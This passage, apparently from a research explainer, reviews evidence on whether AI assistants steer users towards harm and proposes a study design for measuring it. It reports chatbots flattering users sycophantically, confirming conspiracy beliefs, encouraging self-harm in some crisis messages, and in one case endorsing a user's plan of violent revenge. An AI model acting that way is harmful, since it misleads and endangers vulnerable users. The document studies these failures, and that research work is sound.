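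Memory carries the same problem into new conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) explains that a memory system extracts short notes from a conversation, retrieves the relevant ones later, and adds them to what the model reads before it answers. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) found in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* that profiles of this kind made several models, though not all, more likely to agree with the user.

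### Who chose what in one conversation

In a harmless case, the woman asks an assistant for a half-hour home workout. It gives her one, adds that running is good for the heart, and offers to write a beginner's running plan. She accepts, and it writes a ten-week plan that ends with a 10-kilometre race. She then asks which shoes to buy.

| Part of the conversation | Whose choice? |
|---|---|
| A half-hour workout at home | Hers |
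| The particular exercises | The system's, within her request |
| The offer of a running plan | The system's |
| Accepting the offer | Hers, but only after the system made it |
| The race at the end | The system's |
| The question about shoes | Hers, but it may depend on the plan |

Someone who reads only the question about shoes will conclude that she wanted to take up running. She may have wanted to for years, in which case the assistant merely helped. Or she might never have thought of it without the assistant's offer, in which case her question resulted from algorithmic push, just as a subscription can result from a recommendation.

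*Safety Nudges* (2026) classified what people had sought from a chatbot using only the user's messages in each conversation, with the chatbot's replies hidden. Hiding the replies stops them from directly influencing the label, but they have already influenced the user's later messages. The opening message is the best evidence of what a user came for, although memories and one-sided answers from earlier sessions may have affected it too.

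### Why demand doesn't settle the system's share

Suppose someone asks an AI assistant for a plan to live on water alone for 21 days without seeing a doctor. She has chosen the topic and the risk, but the plan doesn't exist until the assistant writes it, and the assistant could decline, explain the danger or suggest something safer. YouTube can remove a video about such a fast or stop recommending it, but the video already exists and its creator can post it elsewhere.

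The number of harmful answers depends on both sides:

harmful answers = harmful requests × chance that the system complies + other requests × chance that it adds something harmful anyway

Two hypothetical assistants each receive 100 harmful requests and 10,000 ordinary ones. Both add something harmful to 0.1% of their answers to ordinary requests, or ten each. The first complies with 40 of the harmful requests and the second with five, so the first gives 50 harmful answers in total and the second 15.

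The first assistant gave 80% of its harmful answers to people who had asked for them, so a researcher could correctly report that user demand largely explains who received them. But if the first assistant behaved like the second, 35 of its 50 harmful answers would disappear even if users asked the same things. The system's design therefore explains why there were so many harmful answers, even though demand can explain which users received them.

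Companies change that design. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes users complaining that a new model agrees with whatever they say, and OpenAI responding that it will change the model. Such a change could alter the answers a great deal even if people kept asking the same questions.

As with recommenders, how much harm we attribute to an assistant depends on the baseline. If the baseline is an assistant that always declines, the first assistant is responsible for all 40 plans it wrote on request. If the baseline is a web search, and 30 of those people would have found an equally dangerous plan that way, the assistant added only ten. Researchers can rarely observe what people would have found elsewhere, and the plans may not be equivalent, since an assistant can adapt a plan to a person's weight and answer her doubts about it.

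A system's ability to decline a request also doesn't mean it should refuse everything on that subject. A woman whose sister has begun a 21-day fast may ask how such fasts work because she wants to talk her sister out of it. A refusal would deny her the warning she needs, and a good answer to her would probably also be a good answer to someone planning such a fast.

Persistence also matters. A user who rewords her request six times before the system complies has done more of the selecting than one who receives the plan on the first attempt, although the system has also had six more chances to refuse.

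## What is known so far about whether AI assistants steer users towards harm?

Randomised experiments have found that AI assistants can make people surer that they are in the right. Chat logs from people who came to harm show that some assistants have gone along with users' delusions and even violent plans. It is far less clear how much harm assistants cause overall. Nobody appears to have studied an assistant as completely as Chen and colleagues studied YouTube, and most existing studies can't separate what users brought to a conversation from what the assistant added.

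### ChatGPT users who call it a friend

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) came closest to a paired design. Researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) studied people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, which lets users talk to it aloud. In November 2024, 4,076 of them answered a short survey offered in a pop-up on ChatGPT's website. Of these, 1,743 were "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. The others came from a random sample of voice users.

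OpenAI could link each person's answers to their account. To protect privacy, a language model rather than a person read each conversation and checked it for emotional cues, such as a user asking for support or the assistant calling the user "honey".

The researchers could match survey answers to classified conversations for only about 400 people, apparently all power users. Compared with the rest, those who considered ChatGPT a friend more often showed signs of loneliness or dependence in their conversations and expressed affection for it. ChatGPT also used pet names with them more often.

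This doesn't show whether ChatGPT's pet names led these people to think of it as a friend, or whether they asked for the pet names because they already did. Chen and colleagues surveyed attitudes before the recording began, but this survey took place in the middle of it. Phang and colleagues accept that they can't connect the model's behaviour to changes in how people used it, partly because they knew nothing about events in users' lives. Considering ChatGPT a friend also isn't necessarily harmful.

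The same project does contain a demonstration of self-selection. In nearly 400,000 conversations from late 2024, most of the emotional cues appeared three to ten times as often when people spoke to ChatGPT as when they typed. But when the researchers randomly assigned people to voice or text, they found no clear evidence that voice led to more emotional conversations. ChatGPT's own messages contained more emotional cues in text than in either of the two voice versions.

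Phang and colleagues conclude that people who want emotional conversations tend to choose voice. That is probably right, but nearly 70% of participants in the trial had never used ChatGPT's voice mode before, and they may have used it differently from people who sought it out.

### A month of assigned conversations

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial in full. Participants used a ChatGPT account for at least five minutes a day over four weeks. The researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 finished.

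Participants were randomly assigned to use the chatbot through text, a voice with a neutral personality or a voice with a more engaging one. They were also randomly assigned to discuss personal matters (such as a treasured memory), practical ones (such as budgeting) or whatever they liked. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

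None of the assigned conditions had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in.

The second result does not establish cause and effect, even though it comes from a randomised trial, because the trial randomised only the ChatGPT version and the topic, and participants chose how long to talk. Phang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.22 between time spent and change in social contact, so usage accounts for about 5% of the variation in that change. People who had less social contact at the start also later used ChatGPT slightly more (a correlation of −0.09), which suggests a little self-selection.

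Higher usage was still linked to less social contact after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting level. That adjustment helps, but it can't account for events during the month. If someone's relationship ended in the second week, they might have had less company and more time to talk to ChatGPT, without either causing the other.

An earlier analysis of the trial, which Phang and colleagues summarise, found that voice users did better than text users with the same amount of usage. But usage is a post-treatment variable, so the assigned condition could have affected it. The engaging voice with a free choice of topic was the most common condition among the heaviest tenth of users, so the voice itself may have kept people talking. If longer conversations harmed them, comparing only people with equal usage would hide part of that harm. It is safer to rely on the later version, which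 found no significant effect of the assigned conditions.

The trial is some evidence against a change of voice or topic having a large effect on the average person within a month. It can't show whether using ChatGPT is better or worse than not using it, because every participant used it. With about 109 people in each of the nine combinations, it could also have missed small effects, or large ones on a few people.

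### Do AI friends make people lonely?

Surveys without records are even weaker evidence about causes. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) describes a Gallup study of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. A third of them had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness. About 93% of all respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship, so even if everyone else had used AI as a companion, roughly four in five companion users would still have had such a friendship.

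People may turn to AI because they are lonely, or AI may make them lonelier by taking up time they would have spent with others. A third factor, such as moving to a new town, could also lead to both loneliness and AI use. A single survey would show the same correlation in all three cases.

Some evidence supports the first direction. According to PsyPost's *Do chatbots fill a social void?*, students in one study were more likely to start a supportive conversation with a chatbot when they felt lonely or were in a bad mood. Students who frequently started these conversations did not necessarily become lonelier over time.

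*Do AI companions make loneliness worse?* (Moen, 2026), a review published by an app company, describes a 12-month study of more than 2,000 adults. Lonelier people later used social chatbots more, and heavier users later became lonelier, which suggests that loneliness and chatbot use reinforce each other. Following people over time gives better evidence than a single survey, but it doesn't rule out a third factor that affects both.

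Even the link between heavy use and loneliness is inconsistent. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports a week-long experiment in which people who sent more messages to a companion chatbot had a larger fall in loneliness, though the result was barely significant (p = 0.046). Fang and colleagues found that heavier users did worse. Neither team randomly assigned how much people talked to the chatbot, and people might talk more because it is cheering them up or because they are having a bad month.

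Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. For 84.4% of them, the most frequent use was productivity, not companionship.

Those who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely than the others (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03). They also met more people in person and spent more time socialising. The difference in loneliness remained two weeks after they went back to using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). Some said they had asked other people for help with tasks they would otherwise have given to an assistant.

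Participants were randomly assigned to stop or continue, so self-selection into heavy use can't explain the result. But they knew which group they were in, and people who give something up for a fortnight may expect to feel better. The p-values also provide only modest evidence. If the effect is real, an assistant can leave users lonelier even when its answers are good, because people stop asking colleagues or friends. That would be a harm of using assistants, but it isn't evidence that they steer anyone towards harmful content.

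### How often conversations go wrong

*Who's in Charge?* examines harmful content in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere used a language model to rate each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, or to take over their moral judgements or personal decisions. They also used the model to check for signs that this had happened.

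| What the rating model found | Share of conversations | Roughly one in |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% | 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had taken an action out of keeping with their values | 0.018% | 5,600 |
| Severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 300 |

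These rates are low, but the researchers point out that a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs.

The rates also depend heavily on what people use the assistant for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three problems, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software development. Software development made up around 40% of all use. The same model would therefore have a much higher average rate in an app where people mostly discuss their relationships.

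Claude most often distorted users' beliefs through *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this is inaccurate or against the user's interests. It rarely did so by inventing things. In one group of conversations, users suspected that people were spying on them, and Claude replied with phrases such as "smoking gun" and "100% certain". The users then came back with larger conspiracies, and Claude confirmed those too.

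In most of the conversations in which beliefs might have become distorted, users sought confirmation of suspicions they already had, got it from the assistant and built on it. The assistant could have questioned those suspicions instead. We can't tell from the study how far the same people would have gone with a more sceptical assistant.

The exact rates are uncertain. In tests, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale has only four levels, so rating a moderate case as severe would still count as within one level. Even a low error rate can also distort the estimate when a problem is this rare. If the model wrongly marked one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes alone would account for about two-thirds of the 0.076%.

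There are also reasons to think the true rates are higher. The researchers missed people who never reported back on the advice they followed, and they deliberately left out conversations in which the user had malicious intent. That exclusion makes sense in a study of whether people lose control of their own beliefs and choices, but it means the figures omit anyone who wanted help to hurt somebody and got it.

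### Nineteen people who came to harm

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people chosen because they had experienced psychological harm from chatbots. Many were members of a support group. Where the model could be identified, it was mostly GPT-4o. About half of the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed whether AI was sentient. One participant died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

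A language model labelled each message and agreed with human judgement 78% of the time. It detected signs of sycophancy in most of the chatbots' messages (the paper gives the share as over 70% in one place and over 80% in another). In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. Another 36.3% restated what the user had said, which counts as sycophancy here, though good listeners also do it.

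These figures can't show that sycophancy caused the delusions. To estimate how much it raises the risk, researchers would need:

relative risk = share of users harmed with a sycophantic assistant ÷ share harmed with a less sycophantic one

Moore and colleagues studied only people who were harmed, so they can't calculate either share. They also excluded logs that showed no signs of delusion. If chatbots flatter everyone about equally, the 70% figure would be about the same among millions of people who came to no harm. The researchers therefore warn against using their labels to tell delusional conversations from ordinary ones.

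The logs are much better evidence of how chatbots responded in a crisis, because we can judge whether an answer was dangerous without a comparison group. The researchers confirmed by hand that users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of these cases, and encouraged or helped with self-harm in 9.9%.

The chatbots did worse with the 82 messages about violence, discouraging it in only 16.7% of cases. The paper gives the share of cases in which they encouraged or assisted it as 17% in one passage and a third elsewhere. One user wanted to kill staff at an AI company that he believed had killed his AI girlfriend. Whatever he brought to the conversation, the chatbot itself suggested that he try to bring her back first, and offered an image of the two of them taking revenge together if he still wanted it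 afterwards.

It is harder to tell who led whom over the longer run. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to imply it was sentient. But the user may have been responding to something the chatbot said earlier. Conversations also went on for more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romance may keep people talking, or people who are enjoying a conversation may be more likely both to flirt and to carry on.

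*DelusionEval* (2026) comes closer to isolating the system's part. It turns transcripts from 18 people who reported delusional spirals into 677 test cases, each a real conversation up to a certain point. When newer models were given these cases, their replies still showed behaviour linked to such spirals.

Every model gets the same conversations, so differences between models can't come from differences between users. However, each conversation includes the original chatbot's replies. If a model agrees that the user has invented faster-than-light travel, it may partly be imitating forty earlier messages that said so. The test therefore measures how well a model gets someone out of a spiral, or at least stops making it worse, but not whether the spiral would have started with that model.

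### An assistant that takes the user's side

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence that an assistant's behaviour changes people, because they assigned that behaviour at random. They first measured how common sycophancy was, and found that 11 leading models approved of users' actions 49% more often than people did.

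Cheng and colleagues give more detail in a 2025 preprint with the same title. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of cases. They also endorsed 47% of a set of statements about harmful actions, such as deceiving someone.

The 47% excludes answers that neither clearly approved nor clearly disapproved. A typical model gave a clear verdict on only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements. If it approved of 47% of those, it explicitly endorsed about 10% of the full set, which is still a lot of bad advice.

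The preprint reports two experiments. In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most human judges thought one person was in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either supported that person or disagreed, and responded as if they were that person. In the second, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The researchers had made the chatbot either sycophantic or not, and checked that the sycophantic version approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models do.

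The table shows how much higher or lower people's ratings were with the sycophantic AI, on scales from 1 to 7, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rating of the AI's answers | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |

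The effects were smaller when people discussed their own lives, as one might expect, since they knew far more about the situation than the AI. An effect of one point out of seven is still substantial for one conversation. The published version reports three experiments with 2,405 people in total, and also finds that a single conversation can make people less willing to take responsibility and repair a relationship.

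This is strong evidence that the AI itself has an effect, because people were randomly assigned to a version. We can't tell whether the sycophantic version made people more stubborn or the other version made them more conciliatory, because neither experiment in the preprint had a group that talked to no AI. Leung and Urminsky had the same problem when they changed people's beliefs about ageing through a chatbot's hidden instructions. Still, it follows that companies can move people in either direction by changing how the assistant responds.

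The experiments measured what people said they would do, not whether they apologised. In the second one, nobody had established who was at fault, so some participants may have been right not to back down, in which case the sycophantic chatbot gave them better advice. The researchers also chose fairly minor conflicts to avoid distressing anyone, so the results don't show whether a sycophantic assistant could talk a person into a delusion or a dangerous fast.

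### Why people may choose the worse answer

The results in the last row of the table give reason to doubt that users will avoid sycophantic assistants. Participants rated the sycophantic answers more highly, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. YouTube viewers could at least see a title before choosing an extreme video, whereas someone who prefers an assistant that agrees with her may simply think it gives better answers.

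*Who's in Charge?* also covers more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had marked with a thumbs up or thumbs down. Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with at least moderate potential to distort their beliefs, moral judgements or actions.

Among conversations with signs that the distortion had actually happened, the results split. Those in which people seemed to have adopted a false belief still got above-average ratings. Those in which they had made a moral judgement or taken an action at odds with their own values got much lower ones. This makes sense, because people who regret sending a message know that something went wrong, whereas people who have come to believe in a conspiracy usually don't. (It is also partly built into the measure, which relies on expressions of regret to detect harmful actions.)

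High ratings don't show that users wanted to be misled. Users may have liked those conversations because they were about personal matters, although the researchers found the same pattern across topics. We also don't know how the same people would have rated a more sceptical answer.

Companies could make assistants more sycophantic by training them on such ratings. The researchers tested this with Anthropic's preference model, which scores possible answers during training by how likely people are to prefer them. They wrote 360 prompts designed to get an assistant to take over the user's judgement, generated 32 answers to each, and used the model to select among them.

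Choosing the answers that the preference model scored highest did not substantially raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgement. This is better than the thumbs-up data might suggest, but this part of the training would still do little to remove the problem. The prompts were artificial and the test covered one company's preference model, so other assistants could be better or worse.

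### How many people, and which ones

Emotional use of ChatGPT is concentrated in a small group, much like extremist viewing on YouTube. Phang and colleagues followed about 6,000 heavy voice users for three months. For most types of emotional cue, most of these users showed the cue in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The cue appeared regularly only among the top tenth of users, and a few people showed it in more than half of their conversations.

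Nobody has shown that harmful conversations are concentrated to the same degree. *Who's in Charge?* examined each conversation separately and didn't track users, so its rates have the same weakness as the prevalence figures that platforms report. Suppose everybody has 1,000 conversations a year and 0.076% of all conversations are severe. If they occur at random, about 53% of users will have at least one during the year:

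1 − (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.53

If severe conversations instead all happen to people for whom one conversation in ten is severe, they affect only about 0.8% of users, each of whom has 100 severe conversations a year. The second case seems more likely, given how the people in Moore and colleagues' study used chatbots, but the published rate is consistent with both.

The evidence on whether users were already vulnerable is also weaker than it looks. In the Claude conversations, the potential for distortion was more common when users showed signs of distress, attachment or dependence. But the same model rated both the user's state and the assistant's behaviour from a single transcript. A user who seems desperate by message 50 may have been fairly calm at message one, and the assistant may have contributed to the change by confirming her fears. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or medical histories,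 and only four of their 19 participants gave any demographic information.

Cheng and colleagues measured personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, and controlling for these hardly changed the effect of sycophancy. They conclude that anyone can be susceptible. That seems fair for feeling vindicated in a quarrel, but it doesn't follow for psychosis or suicide, where a small minority could be at far greater risk than everyone else. Sycophancy could have a mild effect on many people and a severe one on a few.

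It is also hard to tell from records alone whether assistants are getting worse. Among the Claude conversations that users rated, the share with at least moderate potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. A shift towards riskier topics can't fully explain the rise, because the share also rose within those topics. Anthropic had released the models Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 shortly before the sharp increase, so they are an obvious possible cause.

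But the rise came gradually over several months, and signs of vulnerability among users increased over the same period. People may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or the kind of person who leaves ratings may have changed. The researchers don't attribute the rise to any one cause. Running the newer models on the conversations from before June would have shown how much of the rise came from the models.

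## How would a paired survey-and-records study of an AI assistant work?

Running newer models on old conversations would help separate changes in an assistant from changes in its users, but it can't show what people wanted before they started using the assistant. To learn that, researchers would have to survey people first and then see their conversations, much as Chen and colleagues did with YouTube viewers. Several teams now collect chat histories from volunteers, but none appears to have combined them with a survey taken before use and a systematic search for harmful answers. The study described here and its four conditions for deciding who raised a harmful idea are therefore proposals, and the worked examples use invented figures.

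### Chat histories people have already donated

ChatGPT users can download their history and give it to researchers. The 300 people in Karnam and colleagues' study did so under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people the right to see the personal data a company holds about them. The files include the time of each message and the model that wrote each answer. But the researchers surveyed people only after they had donated their files, and mostly asked how they used chatbots, so we can't tell what anyone believed before they first used ChatGPT.

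Other collections have similar gaps. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) uses 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Pakistan, Brazil and Nigeria, but its survey recorded only age, gender and country. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) linked survey answers, including some about well-being, to chats from Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters. Participants uploaded their chats at the end of the survey, so low well-being could be a cause or a result of what they had talked about.

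Samples also shrink quickly. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026), 767 of 2,884 regular ChatGPT users completed an initial study and donated their histories, and 425 of those, about 15% of the original group, returned for a follow-up. Researchers running a paired study should expect similar losses.

### From the first survey to the last

The proposed study would have seven steps:

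1. Recruit a broad sample of adults, plus extra people from groups at higher risk.
2. Before they start using the assistant, ask about their beliefs, health, mood, social life and interests.
3. Collect their conversations for six months, with their consent, along with saved memories, settings and the model behind each answer.
4. Grade the answers against written rules for what counts as harmful.
5. Work out whether the user or the assistant raised each harmful idea.
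6. Repeat the survey at the end and again six months later, and ask what people did with the advice.
7. Send some of the recorded prompts to other models and compare the answers.

Step 2 is the hardest because so many people already use an assistant. Karnam and colleagues cite an OpenAI estimate that 10% of the world's population was using ChatGPT by July 2025. Researchers could instead recruit people who are about to adopt a new product or switch on a feature such as memory, and collect their older chats. The survey would then come before they use the new product or feature, though not before all their AI use.

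The questions could also lead someone who has never considered a water-only fast to ask an assistant about one. Researchers could reduce this risk by including fasting in a long list of topics, and test for it by leaving fasting out for a random third of participants. If that third asked the assistant about fasting less often than the other participants did, the survey had influenced what people typed.

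Karnam and colleagues prefer donated chat histories partly because people wrote those messages without knowing that researchers would read them. A study that surveys people first and records their chats afterwards loses this advantage. Chen and colleagues could compare viewing before and after people installed their extension. A chat study could similarly compare new chats with participants' older histories, but people new to assistants wouldn't have any.

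### Recruiting the people most at risk

If serious harm mostly affects a small group, an ordinary sample will include too few people from that group. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of people who had used chatbots for emotional support, required participants to have had at least one of several experiences in the past year, such as suicidal thoughts, self-harm, emergency mental-health care, or symptoms of a diagnosed condition. A paired study could define the group by the same experiences, but it should not require people to have used a chatbot for support, because that would select them by the behaviour the study is meant to explain. It could also recruit extra people with eating disorders or strong conspiracy beliefs.

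Suppose 5% of users belong to the at-risk group, and researchers recruit 500 of them and 500 others. An ordinary sample of 1,000 would include only about 50 at-risk people. To describe all users, each at-risk participant must count as 0.1 of a person (5% ÷ 50%) and each of the others as 1.9. These unequal weights make the overall average less precise:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ sum of squared weights = 1,000² ÷ 1,810 ≈ 552

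Researchers would thus learn far more about vulnerable users. That seems worth the loss of precision for users in general, where the estimate would be about as precise as one from an ordinary sample of 552.

Getting these people to share their records is harder. If they agreed as rarely as the resentful group in Chen and colleagues' study, researchers would need to invite about 5,000 at-risk people to get 500 participants. *The Rise of AI Companions* found that people were more likely to donate their chats if they had used chatbots for longer, disclosed more about themselves or were single, and less likely to if they used the chatbot more intensively or had higher well-being.

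The researchers corrected for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and adjusts the results. The model can account for unmeasured differences between donors and others, but only by making assumptions about chats the researchers haven't seen. If people withhold their chats because the contents are alarming, the correction may be badly wrong. Asking people why they declined would give some indication of whether this is happening.

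### Grading the answers

The rules for grading harm would need to account for what the user has said, since an explanation of fasting that helps a worried sister could endanger someone who has just mentioned an eating disorder. Graders would therefore read the whole conversation, but wouldn't know the user's survey answers or which product generated the reply. Two specialists should grade some of the same conversations independently to see how often they agree.

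Nobody could read every answer, so a language model would have to make the first pass, with the same risk of false alarms as in the study of Claude. Suppose 300 of 100,000 answers are harmful, and the model catches 90% of these but also flags 0.5% of the harmless ones:

flagged answers = 270 genuine + 499 false alarms = 769

Only about a third of the flags would be right, and the raw count would overstate harm by a factor of about 2.6. People should therefore check every flagged answer. They should also read a random sample of unflagged answers, with more drawn from sensitive topics such as health, to estimate how many harmful answers the grading model missed. A grading model that passes these checks on one assistant may do worse on another that phrases its advice differently, so researchers would have to repeat the checks for each product.

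### Four conditions for unprompted harm

Chen and colleagues counted rabbit-hole events by applying four conditions in order. An equivalent measure would count answers in which an assistant introduced a harmful idea the user had shown no interest in. For example, the woman from earlier sections asks for a workout.

| Condition | Meets it | Fails it |
|---|---|---|
| The answer is harmful | It recommends five days without food | It recommends a lighter breakfast |
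| It goes beyond the request | She asked only for a workout | She asked for a fasting plan |
| The user had not raised the idea in this conversation | Fasting had not come up | She had said that a friend was fasting |
| No earlier chat, saved memory or survey answer points to it | Nothing about fasting anywhere | She had asked about fasting a month before |

Researchers should publish the count after each condition, as Chen and colleagues did, because the final count would leave out a lot of harm. If a user writes that ten days without food will clean her liver and the assistant agrees, the case fails the third condition because she raised the idea. Most of the Claude conversations that may have distorted someone's beliefs would also fail it, so a company's final count could be near zero even if its assistant is sycophantic.

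The fourth condition can also repeat the subscription problem from YouTube. For example, the assistant might recommend a one-day fast in January, when she has asked only for a workout. In February she asks how to extend it to three days, and the system saves a memory that she is interested in fasting. In March she asks for another workout, and the assistant recommends a ten-day fast. The March answer fails the fourth condition because the February chat and the memory both point to fasting, even though her interest began with the assistant's suggestion. A survey in February would make this worse, because she would truthfully report an interest in fasting.

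The remedy is to trace the idea back to its first appearance in her records and note who raised it. A full chat history makes this possible in a way that Chen and colleagues' recordings, which began in July 2020, did not. For example, suppose 100 answers meet the first three conditions:

| Earliest sign of the idea | Answers |
|---|---|
| No earlier sign | 40 |
| The assistant raised it first | 25 |
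| The user raised it first | 20 |
| Unclear, for instance because someone deleted the chat | 15 |

The strict count is 40. It rises to 65 if we include the cases that began with an earlier answer from the assistant, and could reach 80 if we also include the unclear ones. Even these counts don't fully separate algorithmic push from self-selection. She may have heard about fasting from a friend and never mentioned it, or she might have become interested a month later anyway.

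### Sending the same prompt to several models

*Replay* means sending the same recorded prompt to several models. It resembles the method of Hosseinmardi and colleagues, who gave several bots the same YouTube history before letting them diverge. In a chat study, researchers could send the woman's request for a workout to four models with the same saved memories, and grade the answers without knowing which model wrote them. Because the request and memories are identical, any consistent difference between the answers would come from the models.

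A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so researchers need to run each prompt more than once. If the model has a 5% chance of recommending a fast, a single run will miss the problem 95% of the time, and even 20 runs will miss it 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Researchers also need to reproduce the product closely, because consumer apps usually add hidden instructions and tools, and the same model may behave differently without them.

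Replay works well for the first message but not for a long conversation. Suppose the original assistant wrote a fasting plan and the woman then asked what to drink on day four. If another model had talked her out of fasting, she would not have asked that question, so sending her old messages to that model would produce a nonsensical conversation. Including the original assistant's replies, as *DelusionEval* does, keeps the conversation coherent but tests only how a model continues a conversation that another model began.

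To study long conversations, researchers could randomly assign consenting participants to different models, or to the same model with memory on or off, for several months. If the groups later ask different questions, that difference would be part of the assistant's effect. New users would be the best participants, because the experiment on X suggests that taking a system away from established users can miss its lasting effects. It would be wrong to give a vulnerable person a version that researchers expect to be more dangerous, so the trial should compare versions already on sale and have rules for stopping early.

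Simulated users avoid that risk. *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026) built invented personas from donated histories and introduced crises, including suicidal thoughts, into artificial conversations, so no real person had to go through them. The same simulated user can also talk to many models thousands of times.

But the simulation may not behave like the person it imitates. A language model playing a distressed man might accept a sensible warning after two messages, when the real man would have argued for three hours. Researchers could check for this by giving the simulation the first half of a real conversation and comparing its next message with what the person wrote. Passing that test would make the simulation more credible over a few messages, but wouldn't show that it could predict months of use.

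### Comparing products with different users

Companies could compare their products' overall rates of harm, but those rates also depend on what people ask. Here is an invented comparison of two products:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conversations on risky subjects | 4% | 1% |
| Harmful answers in risky conversations | 5% | 8% |
| Harmful answers in ordinary conversations | 0.1% | 0.1% |
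| Overall rate | 0.296% | 0.179% |

The overall rate is:

overall rate = risky share × harmful rate when risky + ordinary share × harmful rate when ordinary

A's overall rate is 4% × 5% + 96% × 0.1% = 0.296%. B's overall rate is lower, but only because its users have fewer risky conversations. In a risky conversation, B is more likely than A to give a harmful answer.

To compare the products fairly, researchers can *reweight* B's results to match A's mix of conversations:

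B with A's mix = 4% × 8% + 96% × 0.1% = 0.416%

B now looks worse than A. The ranking also reverses if we apply B's mix of conversations to A, with A at 0.149% and B at 0.179%. The original rates still describe how often each product's current users receive a harmful answer, but the reweighted rates are more useful to a hospital or school choosing a product for its own people.

Reweighting can go wrong if the assistant helped to make the conversations risky. Suppose half of A's risky conversations began with an ordinary request, such as one for a workout, and turned risky only after A suggested something. If researchers sort conversations by their opening message, only 2% of A's count as risky. In every 100,000 conversations, the 2,000 with risky openings produce 100 harmful answers and the other 98,000 produce 196, so A's rate for ordinary openings is really 0.2%.

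Suppose B never does this, so its figures stay the same. If we reweight B's figures to A's mix of opening messages, B's rate is 0.258% (2% × 8% + 98% × 0.1%), below A's 0.296%, so the ranking reverses again. The earlier calculation attributed A's own steering to its users. Sorting by the opening message is therefore safer, although memories from earlier chats can influence that message too.

The categories also have to be fine enough to separate topics that differ in difficulty. If B's few risky conversations are mostly about suicide and A's are mostly about dieting, the gap between an 8% rate for B and a 5% rate for A might reflect the difficulty of the questions. Replaying the same opening messages on both products would help show whether it does.

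### How many conversations are enough?

Finding no harmful answers doesn't show that there are none. If each conversation has probability p of containing one, the chance of seeing none in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a simple rule:

95% upper bound on p ≈ 3 ÷ n

With no harmful answers in 3,000 conversations, the true rate could still be about 0.1%, or one in 1,000.

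Conversations by the same person aren't independent, though. If a study the size of Karnam and colleagues', with 138,231 conversations from 300 people, found no harmful answers, the rule would give an upper bound of about 0.002% of conversations. But if harm depends mainly on who is talking, the safer calculation is 3 ÷ 300, so up to 1% of users could be affected without the study including any of them.

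Comparing two products requires an even larger sample. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing A's 5% from B's 8%, researchers would need about 1,060 risky conversations with each product. Because only 1% of B's conversations are risky, they would have to collect about 106,000 conversations with B. Karnam and colleagues' participants averaged about 19 conversations a month, so roughly 900 such users would take six months to produce that many, and more users would be needed if a few people have most of the risky conversations. Recruiting extra at-risk people would reduce the total, as would replay, because researchers could send the same 1,060 prompts to both products.

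### Updates and phones

A company may well replace its model during the six months, and the follow-up survey would then measure the effect of both versions. The donated files list the model behind each answer, so researchers can analyse the versions separately. But companies can alter a model or its instructions without changing its name. Researchers could send the product the same set of prompts every week, which would help them detect such changes. They should save the answers because they can't query a model after the company withdraws it.

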